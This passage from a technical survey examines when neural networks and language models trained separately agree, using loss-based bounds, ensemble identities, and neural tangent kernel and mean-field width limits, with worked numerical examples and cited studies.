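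Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a value of 0.317 nats per byte for recent web text, which is the best fit to 28 groups of models from five families. Their statistical criterion accepted values from 0.260 to 0.352, but the top of that range is impossible because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has already reached a loss of 0.334 on this text. For two models with that loss, the best fit gives a bound of 0.18 per byte on their disagreement, while a value of 0.260 gives a bound of 0.38.

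The choice of formula can matter even more. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on program code and fitted two formulas to their losses. The Chinchilla formula gave an irreducible loss of 0.219, while the more flexible Farseer formula gave practically zero. Both fitted well, with average errors of 1.03% and 0.82% respectively. The best of their larger test runs had a loss of 0.254. About 14% of that loss is excess under Chinchilla and all of it is excess under Farseer, so the bound on disagreement is 2.7 times as large under Farseer. Farseer also predicted the larger runs better, but that is weak evidence about the limit of infinite size and data.

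Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a value near zero. Almost every passage of 4,095 tokens occurs only once in a training corpus, so within that corpus the passage determines the next token. This is correct for a finite corpus, but it is the wrong quantity for the argument about agreement, because a model could reach zero loss on such a corpus by memorizing it and still do badly on new text. Luo and colleagues allow that an idealized, infinite source of text may have a positive irreducible loss.

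Evidence from new contexts is more relevant. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss of four models with one to eight billion parameters depends on the amount of preceding text. On web pages, the loss per character kept falling as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. This is consistent with, but doesn't prove, an older conjecture that the irreducible loss per character goes to zero as the context grows. On poems, the loss did seem to level off.

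Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, describe the decline with a power law. The gap $H_n-H_\infty$ falls roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$, where $H_n$ is the irreducible loss with $n$ tokens of context and $H_\infty$ is its limit. They estimated $\gamma$ at 0.325 for a collection of short stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles, so each doubling of the context shrinks the gap by about 20% for the stories and 17% for Wikipedia. They based these estimates on the losses of trained models at short contexts, where more data had nearly stopped improving the loss.

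Each context length has its own irreducible loss. The estimate of 0.593 bits per byte for Kimi-K2-Base applies to contexts of up to 512 bytes, so the irreducible loss could still approach zero as the context grows. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats irreducible loss more generally as the uncertainty left by relevant information missing from the input. Adding a useful document would therefore lower it, as a longer context would. Neither change necessarily makes two models agree more, because the bound on their disagreement tightens only if the model's loss falls by more than the irreducible loss.

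A more basic objection, from Barkeshli and colleagues, is that natural language has no intrinsic entropy because no true generating process exists to define the probabilities. One can get around this by fixing a sampling procedure, such as drawing random pages from a particular web crawl, but the bound then applies only to text sampled that way.

### Rare contexts and long texts

Because the bound limits an average, two models can satisfy it and still disagree almost completely in some contexts. Suppose both are perfect except in one context in a thousand, where only one next token is possible. In those contexts, each model gives the correct token a probability of 0.7%, and the two models put the rest on different wrong tokens. The excess loss there is about 5 nats, which adds only 0.005 nats to the average. The average distance between the models is 0.001, well below the bound of 0.1, but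 the distance in the affected contexts is 0.99. The models could differ this much on every question about some obscure subject, and testing them on ordinary text would hardly reveal it.

Agreement on each token also does not imply agreement on whole texts. The KL divergence between two distributions over texts of $T$ tokens is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so an average excess of $\varepsilon$ per token adds up to $T\varepsilon$ for the text. The distance between two equally good models' distributions over whole texts is therefore at most $\sqrt{2T\varepsilon}$. With the estimated excess of Kimi-K2-Base, this bound reaches 1 after about 16 bytes, or three to four tokens, and then guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 over 1,000 tokens would require an excess of at most five millionths of a nat per token.

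A distance near 1 between whole-text distributions means that someone who knew both could nearly always tell which model had written a given text. The distance may come only from slight preferences for certain words, repeated many times, but it can also come from serious faults that barely raise the loss. Suppose a model matches the true distribution, except that at each token it has a 0.1% chance of producing a symbol that never occurs in real text, after which it writes nonsense. Its excess loss is only 0.001 nats per token, because the test text never contains the symbol and the loss therefore doesn't measure what the model writes after it. But when the model generates 1,000 tokens of its own, it has a 63% chance of starting to write nonsense. A second model with the same fault but different nonsense would have an equally low loss, and the two models' distributions over texts of that length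 would be 0.63 apart.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. In the worst case, even an excess loss of around $1/T$ per token gives no useful control over the average unpredictability of generated text. They also found the problem in the models of the time. GPT-2 was on average as uncertain on real text as if it were choosing among 23.7 equally likely words, and this number rose to 61.2 in its own long outputs.

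GPT-2 is long out of date, and errors need not build up at the worst possible rate. In Majumdar's analysis, the accumulated error stays bounded when each token depends mainly on nearby ones, as in structured output like code, but not when dependencies span the whole text. Checking and correcting the output at intervals reduces the accumulated error. Whether two models produce similar long texts therefore depends on the task as well as on their loss per token.

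### Models trained on different text

Models trained on different corpora have different targets. Suppose that after the letters "colo", the next letter is "u" 90% of the time in one corpus and 10% of the time in another, with "r" making up the rest. Two models that fit their own corpora perfectly both have zero excess loss, but their distance in this context is 0.8. For a given context, the bound for such models needs a third term, the distance between the two true distributions:

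$$\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|q_1)}+\mathrm{TV}(p_1,p_2)+\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|q_2)}.$$

This term can be small even for corpora that look quite different. Two corpora might mix the same sources, such as news, code and fiction, in different proportions. A few sentences of context usually reveal which source a text comes from, and after that the two targets are nearly the same.

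Testing both models on the same text removes the extra term, because the derivation uses only their losses on that text. A mismatch between corpora then appears as excess loss. On text from the first corpus, the model that fits the second has an excess loss of 1.76 nats after "colo". The derivation does not refer to the training data, so the bound of 0.30 applies to Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base even though different companies trained them. Companies usually train base models like these further to make chat assistants. The bound does not carry over to the assistants, because that training has objectives other than predicting text.

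The bound for one kind of text also does not apply to others. Scheibner and colleagues found much higher losses on poems than on web pages or Wikipedia articles, and could not tell whether poetry is inherently less predictable or the models had seen too little of it. If the models had seen too little poetry, their excess loss on poems would be large, and two models with nearly optimal losses on web pages could still differ widely in how they continue a poem.

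## Why models can agree without being nearly optimal

The low-loss argument compares each model with the true distribution, so it guarantees little while models are far from optimal. Eaton and colleagues instead compare two models with their average. If averaging the predictions hardly lowers the error, the models must already predict nearly the same thing, however wrong they are. The resulting bound on disagreement depends on how much a larger network could improve on the models, which may be very little even when their error is high.

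### Disagreement and the benefit of averaging

Suppose two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ predict a number $y$, and let $\bar f$ be the average of their predictions. Writing MSE for the mean squared error and $D$ for the mean squared difference between the models, the midpoint identity is

$$D(f_1,f_2)=2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_1)+\mathrm{MSE}(f_2)-2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f)\big).$$

To prove it, let $r_1=f_1-y$ and $r_2=f_2-y$ be the two errors. The models differ by $r_1-r_2$, and their average has the error $(r_1+r_2)/2$. Expanding the squares gives

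$$(r_1-r_2)^2=2r_1^2+2r_2^2-4\left(\frac{r_1+r_2}{2}\right)^2,$$

and taking the mean over the data gives the identity.

For example, if the correct value is 10 and the models predict 12 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16. The average prediction, 13, has a squared error of 9. The formula gives 2 × (4 + 16 − 2 × 9) = 4, which is the squared difference between 12 and 14. If both models predict 14, all three squared errors are 16 and the formula gives zero.

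According to *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023), Krogh and Vedelsby published a version of the identity for any number of models in 1994. Researchers usually cite it to show that pooled predictions have a lower error than the average member of the pool. Eaton and colleagues instead use the identity to turn a limit on how much averaging can help into a limit on how much the models disagree, which doesn't require building the averaged model.

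### From the learning curve to a bound

Let $R(n)$ be the lowest mean squared error that any ReLU network with at most $n$ hidden units can reach on the data distribution. The average of two networks of size $n$ is generally not a network of size $n$, but a network of size $2n$ can always compute it. One places the two networks side by side, connects both to the same input, and makes the output half of the first network's output plus half of the second's. With one hidden layer each, this is

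$$\bar f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{a_j}{2}\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{a'_j}{2}\,\sigma(w'_j\cdot x+b'_j).$$

The error of the average therefore cannot be lower than $R(2n)$. If training brings both networks within $\varepsilon$ of $R(n)$, the identity gives

$$D(f_1,f_2)\le 4\big(R(n)-R(2n)+\varepsilon\big).$$

$R(n)$ is a learning curve, and the bound depends on how far it falls when network size $n$ doubles. Suppose doubling the size lowers the best error from 0.20 to 0.19. Two networks that both reach 0.20 then have a mean squared disagreement of at most 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, or a typical difference of at most 0.2. If each network's error is 0.005 above the best for its size, the limit rises to 4 × 0.015 = 0.06.

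If the labels lie between 0 and 1, a mean squared error of 0.20 is poor, because always answering 0.5 never gives an error above 0.25. A bound that relies on near-perfect prediction is therefore of little use here. Comparing both models with the labels gives $D\le2(\mathrm{MSE}(f_1)+\mathrm{MSE}(f_2))$, which is 0.8. Comparing them with the Bayes-optimal predictor gives a bound of four times the excess loss, which is 0.6 if the irreducible loss is 0.05. The midpoint bound is 15 times tighter than the Bayes-optimal one.

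Eaton and colleagues show that the factor of 4 is nearly the best possible for stacking, a method that trains $k$ models separately and combines their predictions by linear regression. Stacking obeys the same kind of bound, with $k$ in place of $n$. In their example, each base model equals the target plus its own independent noise. If the target has a mean square of 1, the noise has a mean square of 0.1 and each learner uses one base model, two learners disagree by 0.165, while the bound is 0.173. With less noise, the disagreement is closer to the bound. They give no such example for neural networks, where the bound may be looser.

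The proof uses only the networks' outputs, so it shows nothing about their weights, wiring or representations.

### Agreement between models that are both wrong

Suppose the labels are 0 or 1, equally often, and follow a rule so complex that no network with fewer than 1,000 hidden units can do better than always answering 0.5. A network with 1,000 units can compute the rule. The lowest mean squared error is then 0.25 at both 400 and 800 units, so any two optimal networks with 400 units agree perfectly, although both are useless. At 600 units, the bound on disagreement jumps to 1 because doubling to 1,200 units would remove the error. But the best networks with 600 units still all answer 0.5, so networks can agree even where the learning curve is steep.

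Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from picking a wrong option at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered questions about Colombian law wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

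Both comparisons are examples of models agreeing on wrong answers, but they do not test the theorem. They involve different models, often trained on different data, and are based on choices rather than numerical predictions.

### How fast the bound falls with size

In many experiments the error follows a power law, $R(n)=R^*+c\,n^{-\gamma}$, where $R^*$ is the irreducible loss. The drop over one doubling is then

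$$R(n)-R(2n)=c\,(1-2^{-\gamma})\,n^{-\gamma}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the bound on disagreement is $4(1-2^{-\gamma})$ times the excess loss, so the bound and the excess loss fall at the same rate. According to Eaton and colleagues, $\gamma$ is typically between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks.

| Exponent $\gamma$ | Bound on disagreement, as a multiple of the excess loss | Increase in size that halves the bound |
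|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | about a million times |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 4 times |

Comparing models with the Bayes-optimal predictor gives a multiple of 4 in every row. The midpoint bound is far tighter when the learning curve is very shallow, but it then improves very slowly as models grow. It also never falls below $4\varepsilon$, so larger models alone cannot bring it to zero if training keeps missing the best error by the same amount.

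Even without a power law, the learning curve cannot stay steep. With labels between 0 and 1, the best error starts at 0.25 or less and never rises with size. At most 25 doublings of the size can each lower it by 0.01 or more. The bound is therefore at most 0.04 plus $4\varepsilon$ at some size up to $2^{25}$, about 34 million hidden units. This holds for any task, but the curve can become steep again at larger sizes.

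In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. Every run failed at the smallest size. At intermediate sizes, where performance changed quickly, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. At larger sizes most runs succeeded. Agreement between runs was therefore high at the smallest size, fell at intermediate sizes, and rose again at larger ones. The failed runs at intermediate sizes were also far from the best possible at their size, since other seeds did much better with the same architecture.

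### Classifiers and language models

The theorem extends to other losses that are strongly convex in the model's outputs, meaning they curve upward by at least a fixed amount $\mu$ in every direction. The factor of 4 becomes $8/\mu$, which equals 4 for squared error because $\mu=2$. Cross-entropy over more than two tokens does not qualify, because the loss stays the same when probability moves among the tokens that did not come next.

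Cross-entropy has an exact identity of its own, however, which Wood and colleagues derive as part of a general theory. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two predictions, and pool them by averaging their log probabilities:

$$g(y)=\frac{\sqrt{q_1(y)\,q_2(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\sqrt{q_1(y)\,q_2(y)}.$$

Whichever token comes next, the loss of $g$ is the average of the two models' losses plus $\log Z$, which is zero or negative. Pooling therefore lowers the loss by $-\log Z$, and the mean of this over contexts is the spread. Two networks side by side can compute $g$ by averaging their final outputs before these become probabilities. The spread is therefore at most $R(n)-R(2n)+\varepsilon$, where $R$ now stands for cross-entropy. Pinsker's inequality and the triangle inequality then give

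$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2)\big]\le\sqrt{2\big(R(n)-R(2n)+\varepsilon\big)}.$$

This bound is the low-loss bound with the excess loss replaced by $\varepsilon$ plus the possible reduction in loss from doubling the model's size. In a transformer, the construction also requires layers to rescale the activations of the two halves separately, but standard designs rescale them together.

No such identity holds for the share of wrong labels. Suppose two of three classifiers choose "cat" and the third chooses "dog". If the image shows a cat, the majority vote is right, while the classifiers' average error rate is one third. If it shows a dog, the vote is wrong, while their average error rate is two thirds. The disagreement is the same in both cases, but pooling helps in the first and hurts in the second. Wood and colleagues prove that, for this loss, the effect of pooling depends on the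 true labels under any rule for combining the votes.

### Whether trained models come close to the best for their size

The theorem assumes that each model's error on the whole data distribution, not just the training set, is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest attainable at its size. For neural networks, Eaton and colleagues also let training choose any wiring of the $n$ units. Real training usually fixes the architecture, follows gradients that may not lead to the best weights, and uses limited data.

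Limited data alone can weaken the guarantee considerably. In Barkeshli and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula, the model's excess loss is 0.16 nats per token, with roughly 0.09 from limited size and 0.07 from limited data. With a size exponent of 0.34, doubling the model would save about 0.02 nats. If two such models reached the best loss for their size, their average total variation distance could be at most about 0.19, compared with 0.56 under the low-loss argument. But their loss is 0.07 nats higher than that because of limited data, and including this in $\varepsilon$ raises the bound to 0.42.

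When data are very scarce, the measured learning curve can be very misleading. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With well-tuned penalties on large weights, the loss fell toward a projected limit of 3.43 as the models grew. The fitted curve puts a model with 300 million parameters at about 3.60, so even unlimited growth should lower the loss by only about 0.17. Yet averaging the outputs of three such models gave a loss below 3.43. The models disagreed more than would be possible under the measured curve if each were the best of its size.

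Another experiment confirms that the models were not nearly optimal. A model with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate a pool of eight models, also reached a loss below 3.43. A network of this size can therefore compute a function at least 0.17 nats better than the one direct training produced.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found a similar advantage for pooling with 100 million tokens in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*. For the same training compute, four pooled models had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width. In their experiments, the loss on held-out text reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Fitting the training set more closely can take a model further from the lowest possible error on the data distribution.

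The measured curve was a better guide in most of the comparisons by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. With the same total parameter count and training data, most pools of two or three models still had a higher loss than a single larger model. When a pair had a higher loss, its spread was smaller than the measured gain from doubling the size, as the bound would suggest. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that pools will overtake single models at larger sizes, because the spread falls more slowly with size than the loss does.

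Like the low-loss bound, this bound applies only to inputs from the distribution on which the losses are defined. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the spread could be several times higher on specialized material, such as chess games, chemical notation and formal proofs, than on ordinary text. Some pools already beat the larger model on this material.

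## Whether infinitely wide networks learn a deterministic function

The bounds above use a model's loss to limit disagreement. Other theory tracks the effect of the random initial weights through training as the width $N$ goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues compare such limits to the thermodynamic limit in physics, where the motions of single molecules average out and a gas has a definite pressure. If the randomness of single units averages out in the same way, every seed gives the same learned function, even if that function has a high loss. Whether this happens depends on the parameterization, which is the rule for how initial weights, output scale and learning rates change with width.

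### The scale of the output

Take a network with one hidden layer, without the constants $b_j$ and with a scaling factor $s_N$ in front:

$$f(x)=s_N\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

All initial weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The terms of the sum have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so the variance of the sum grows in proportion to $N$. The initial output therefore has the same variance at every width when $s_N=1/\sqrt N$, but its variance falls as $1/N$ when $s_N=1/N$.

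For ReLU units and an input vector of length 1, each term has a variance of 1/2. The mean squared difference between the outputs of two seeds is twice the variance of the output, so it is 1 at every width with the factor $1/\sqrt N$ and $1/N$ with the factor $1/N$. Two untrained networks with 10,000 units typically differ by about 1 with the first factor and 0.01 with the second.

The factor $1/N$ also shrinks the gradients, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to $N$, or training would hardly change the function. The two choices lead to different kinds of training, and how much the function varies between seeds at initialization does not by itself determine how much it varies after training.

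### The neural tangent kernel limit

A gradient step on an example $(x',y')$ also changes the prediction at other inputs. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$ and the loss $\frac12(f(x')-y')^2$, the output at $x$ changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\Theta(x,x')\,(f(x')-y'),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_k}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_k},$$

where the sum runs over all weights $\theta_k$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the function $\Theta$ in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how strongly training on $x'$ moves the prediction at $x$.

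Every derivative contains the factor $1/\sqrt N$, so $\Theta$ is an average over the $N$ units. By the law of large numbers, it approaches the same value for every seed. Each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt N$ during training, which is too little to change $\Theta$, but the $N$ small movements together still change the output by a finite amount. In the limit, the kernel stays constant during training, and the outputs obey a linear differential equation.

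Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, solved this equation for the squared loss. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $Y$ their labels and $f_0$ the initial function. A network trained to completion then computes

$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}Y+f_0(x)-\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}f_0(X).$$

Here $\Theta_{XX}$ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and $\Theta_{xX}$ the row of values between $x$ and each of them. Only $f_0$ depends on the seed. By the central limit theorem, its values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, with mean zero and a covariance $K$ that depends on the architecture. Because $f_\infty$ is linear in $f_0$, the trained outputs are normally distributed as well, with

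$$\text{mean}\;\;\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}Y,$$

$$\text{variance}\;\;K_{xx}-2\,\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}K_{Xx}+\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}K_{XX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\Theta_{Xx}.$$

The variance is zero at the training inputs and generally positive elsewhere, and greater width does not reduce it.

The ReLU network above shows how large it can be. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$,

$$K=\frac{\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{2\pi},\qquad \Theta=K+\frac{(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{2\pi}.$$

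Suppose the training set contains a single input, labeled 1. The table gives the outputs of infinitely wide networks at other inputs after training.

| Angle to the training input | Mean output over seeds | Variance over seeds | Mean squared difference between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 60° | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 90° | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
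| 180° | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Before training, the variance was 0.5 at every angle. Training removed all of it at the training input, about a third at 60° and none on the opposite side.

Lee and colleagues also proved that if the learning rate is below a threshold, a finite-width network stays within order $1/\sqrt N$ of the linear solution throughout training. They trained 100 networks with layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples, and the mean and variance of the outputs closely matched the formulas. The formulas assume squared loss. Under cross-entropy, some outputs keep growing late in training, and the linear approximation can become much worse.

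### Removing the leftover randomness

The last two terms of $f_\infty$ contain all the randomness that remains. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) interprets them together as the part of $f_0$ that the same network would fail to reproduce if it started from a zero output and trained on the values of $f_0$ at the training inputs. Training therefore removes the initial function only as far as the network can reconstruct it from the training data.

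More data help, but sometimes very slowly. Chen, Li and Lin (2024) proved in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* that with a random initial function $f_0$, the error falls no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the input dimension. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many examples in 9 dimensions and about a thousand times as many in 27. This holds even if the target is very smooth, because the network effectively has to learn the target minus $f_0$, and $f_0$ is rough.

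Zhang and colleagues remove the problem by starting from an output of exactly zero. They make two copies of the network with identical initial weights and use

$$f(x)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,f^{(1)}(x)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,f^{(2)}(x).$$

The copies' outputs cancel at the start, but their gradients differ, so they separate during training. The kernel stays the same because each copy contributes half of it. For a network with one hidden layer, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) describes this as duplicating every hidden unit with the opposite output weight. With $f_0=0$, the variance formula no longer applies and every seed learns the mean function in the table.

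In this limit, the learned function can be random or deterministic with the same kernel and data. The network's hidden units barely change in either case, which is why researchers call this behavior lazy training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that lazy training comes from the scale of the output rather than from width itself. With a suitable scale factor, essentially any model can train this way if its initial output is close to zero.

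### The mean-field limit

With the factor $1/N$ and a learning rate of $\eta N$, a gradient step on $(x',y')$ changes the weights of unit $j$ as follows:

$$a_j\leftarrow a_j-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x'),$$

$$w_j\leftarrow w_j-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x')\,x'.$$

A unit's update depends only on its own weights, the example and the error $f(x')-y'$, which is the same for all units. At the start, the units are independent draws from one distribution and $f$ is an average over them, so for large $N$ the output is close to its expected value of zero and the error is practically the same for every seed. Since every unit applies the same rule with the same error, the units are still independent draws after the step, though from a new distribution. Their average is therefore again deterministic, and the same argument applies to the next step.

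A linear network makes this concrete. Let $\sigma(z)=z$, let the input be a single number, and take one step with $\eta=\frac12$ on the example $x'=1$, $y'=1$. The initial output is the average of $a_jw_j$, which goes to zero. The step adds $\frac12w_j$ to $a_j$ and $\frac12a_j$ to $w_j$, so the new output at 1 is the average of

$$\left(a_j+\tfrac12w_j\right)\left(w_j+\tfrac12a_j\right)=\tfrac54a_jw_j+\tfrac12a_j^2+\tfrac12w_j^2.$$

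The three averages on the right go to 0, $\frac12$ and $\frac12$, so every infinitely wide network reaches the target of 1 exactly. The output is typically off by about 0.1 with 100 units and by about 0.01 with 10,000.

The hidden units have changed substantially, with the correlation between incoming and outgoing weights rising from zero to 0.8. With the factor $1/\sqrt N$ and a learning rate of $\frac12$, one step would also bring the output to 1 in the limit, but each weight would move by only about $1/\sqrt N$, so the correlation would stay near zero.

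Two wide networks trained in the mean-field way still have different weights when compared unit by unit, but their units have the same distribution, which doesn't depend on the order of the units. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) proved that in a suitable limit this distribution follows a deterministic differential equation during stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few examples.

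### Deep networks and the choice of parameterization

The argument is harder for deep networks, because each unit in a later layer takes input from all $N$ units in the previous layer through random weights. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed that the activations in a layer still behave like independent draws at every step of training, provided the number of steps does not grow with the width. They used this result to classify parameterizations in which the scale of each layer, the scale of its initial weights and the learning rate are powers of $N$.

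Some of these parameterizations are unusable. In the standard parameterization, the default in common software, a single step at a fixed learning rate can change the output by an amount proportional to $N$. The learning rate then has to shrink as $1/N$, which leads to a kernel limit. Other parameterizations are trivial, meaning the learning rate is so small that the function never changes in the limit.

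For all the remaining parameterizations, Yang and Hu proved that either the last hidden layer's representation changes during training or the function follows kernel gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. Their proof assumes tanh units or a smooth version of ReLU. In every limit where the representation changes, the initial output is zero and the trained function is deterministic.

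They also found the parameterization in which every layer changes as much as possible without the outputs diverging. This maximal update parameterization divides the standard network's output by a further $\sqrt N$, keeps the learning rate fixed as the width grows, and multiplies the first layer's gradients by $N$. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field parameterization.

| Parameterization | Initial function at infinite width | Representation during training | Trained function, same data order |
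|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate proportional to $1/N$ | random | fixed | random away from the training data |
| Neural tangent kernel | random | fixed | random away from the training data |
| Neural tangent kernel with two canceling copies | zero | fixed | deterministic |
| Mean-field or maximal update | zero | changes | deterministic |

An infinitely wide network can learn a deterministic function without feature learning, as the canceling copies show. But feature learning greatly affects what the network learns. In Yang and Hu's experiment with word embeddings, the kernel limit left the vectors for US cities and states essentially random, while the maximal update limit separated cities from states.

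The word "fixed" in the table needs qualifying because, although the change in each hidden unit vanishes in the kernel limit, the combined size of the changes across the last hidden layer does not (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*). This is compatible with the dichotomy because if $N$ activations each change by about $1/\sqrt N$, the whole vector moves by a distance of order 1, while its length is of order $\sqrt N$. In the limit, similarity scores that average over units are therefore the same as before training.

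### Corrections at finite width

Real networks have finite width, so they differ from these limits. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated the leading differences for networks that learn features. For a fixed task and training time, the output of a network of width $N$ deviates from the infinite-width function by a seed-dependent amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. The variance between seeds is of order $1/N$, so doubling the width roughly halves the mean squared disagreement.

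The average over seeds also differs from the infinite-width function by an amount of order $1/N$. Averaging many narrow networks therefore removes the variance but does not reproduce one very wide network. Finite width also changes the speed of training, which complicates comparisons after the same number of steps.

The constant in front of $1/N$ can be large. In a two-layer linear network with $n$ uncorrelated training inputs, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the variance of the predictions on the training set is of order $n/N$. The approximation breaks down when $n$ is comparable to $N$. In online training, where every example is new, the same model gives a variance proportional to the input dimension divided by $N$. Large language models train on far more tokens than they have units in a layer, so the $1/N$ rule alone is not enough to estimate how much they disagree.

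Stronger feature learning reduced the variance in the two-layer networks. In a network trained on one example, the variance at that example rose at first and then disappeared as the network fitted the label. Some variance remained at a separate test input, but less when the hidden units had changed more. Depth increases the variance, because each layer passes its random deviations on to the next. In a linear network of depth 4, stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance during training, though it made the random part of the kernels smaller relative to their mean.

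Unlimited data can further reduce the disagreement between seeds. In *Parameters as interacting particles*, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden studied mean-field networks that follow the gradient of the true expected loss. For a network of width $N$, deviations between seeds start at order $1/\sqrt N$ and shrink to about $1/N$ late in training, because every run approaches the same target. With a constant of 1 and a width of 1,000, they would fall from about 0.03 to 0.001. Training on small random batches adds noise, and keeping that noise small enough may require batches that grow as $N^2$.

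Bordelon and Pehlevan derived their results at the level of rigor usual in physics, without a formal proof. Their wider convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 varied less at equal training accuracy, which matches the direction they predicted, but how well the rates hold at realistic widths has to be determined by experiment.

### What the limit still depends on

Infinite width removes the effect of the initial weights, but a seed also fixes the order of the data, and in Yang and Hu's theorem the limiting function depends on the whole training sequence. Suppose the linear network above is trained for one pass with $\eta=\frac12$ on a training set that contains the input 1 twice, once with the label 1 and once with the label 0. If the label 1 comes first, the output rises to 1 and then falls back to 0. If the label 0 comes first, the output stays at 0 and then rises to 1. Two infinitely wide networks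 trained in these different orders therefore end with outputs of 0 and 1 for the same input, and neither gives the best answer of $\frac12$.

Smaller steps weaken this effect: with a learning rate ten times lower, the two orders give 0.09 and 0.10. *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input* (2024) explains that many mean-field results let the step size go to zero as the number of units goes to infinity. The effect of example order then also averages out. Practical training uses steps as large as stability allows, so assuming vanishing steps is less realistic than assuming large width.

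The limit also depends on the other training settings. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, describe the final function of infinitely wide networks that learn features. With weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero, the trained network for the squared loss computes

$$f(x)=k(x)^{\top}\left(K+\lambda\kappa I\right)^{-1}Y.$$

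This resembles the mean formula of the tangent kernel limit, but the kernel values in $k(x)$ and $K$ come from the end of training and have adapted to the data. $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the architecture. Weight decay gradually erases the direct influence of the initial weights. Without it, that influence persists and the formula fails, although the function is still the same for every seed.

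Adding random noise to the weights during training changes the adapted kernel, and so does changing the strength of feature learning. Networks trained with the same settings could therefore agree perfectly with each other and still learn a different function from networks trained with other settings.

The result also depends on how depth and width grow together. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite work showing that when depth is large relative to width, the tangent kernel varies strongly between seeds. If width goes to infinity first and depth afterwards, the kernel is deterministic, but the trained function no longer distinguishes between new inputs. St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that increasing depth and training time at suitable rates as the data set grows prevents this collapse.

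### Agreement on a function that is not optimal

The example with one training input also shows why a deterministic function need not be the Bayes-optimal predictor. With two canceling copies, every infinitely wide network predicts 0.47 at an angle of 60°, whatever the correct value there is, because the training set contains no information about that value. If the correct value is −1, the squared error is 2.16 for every seed.

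Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected error of a network with a random initial function equals the error of the network that starts from zero plus the variance that the initial function adds. In this example, a random start would add 0.32 to the error of 2.16, and eliminating the disagreement between networks would remove only that 0.32.

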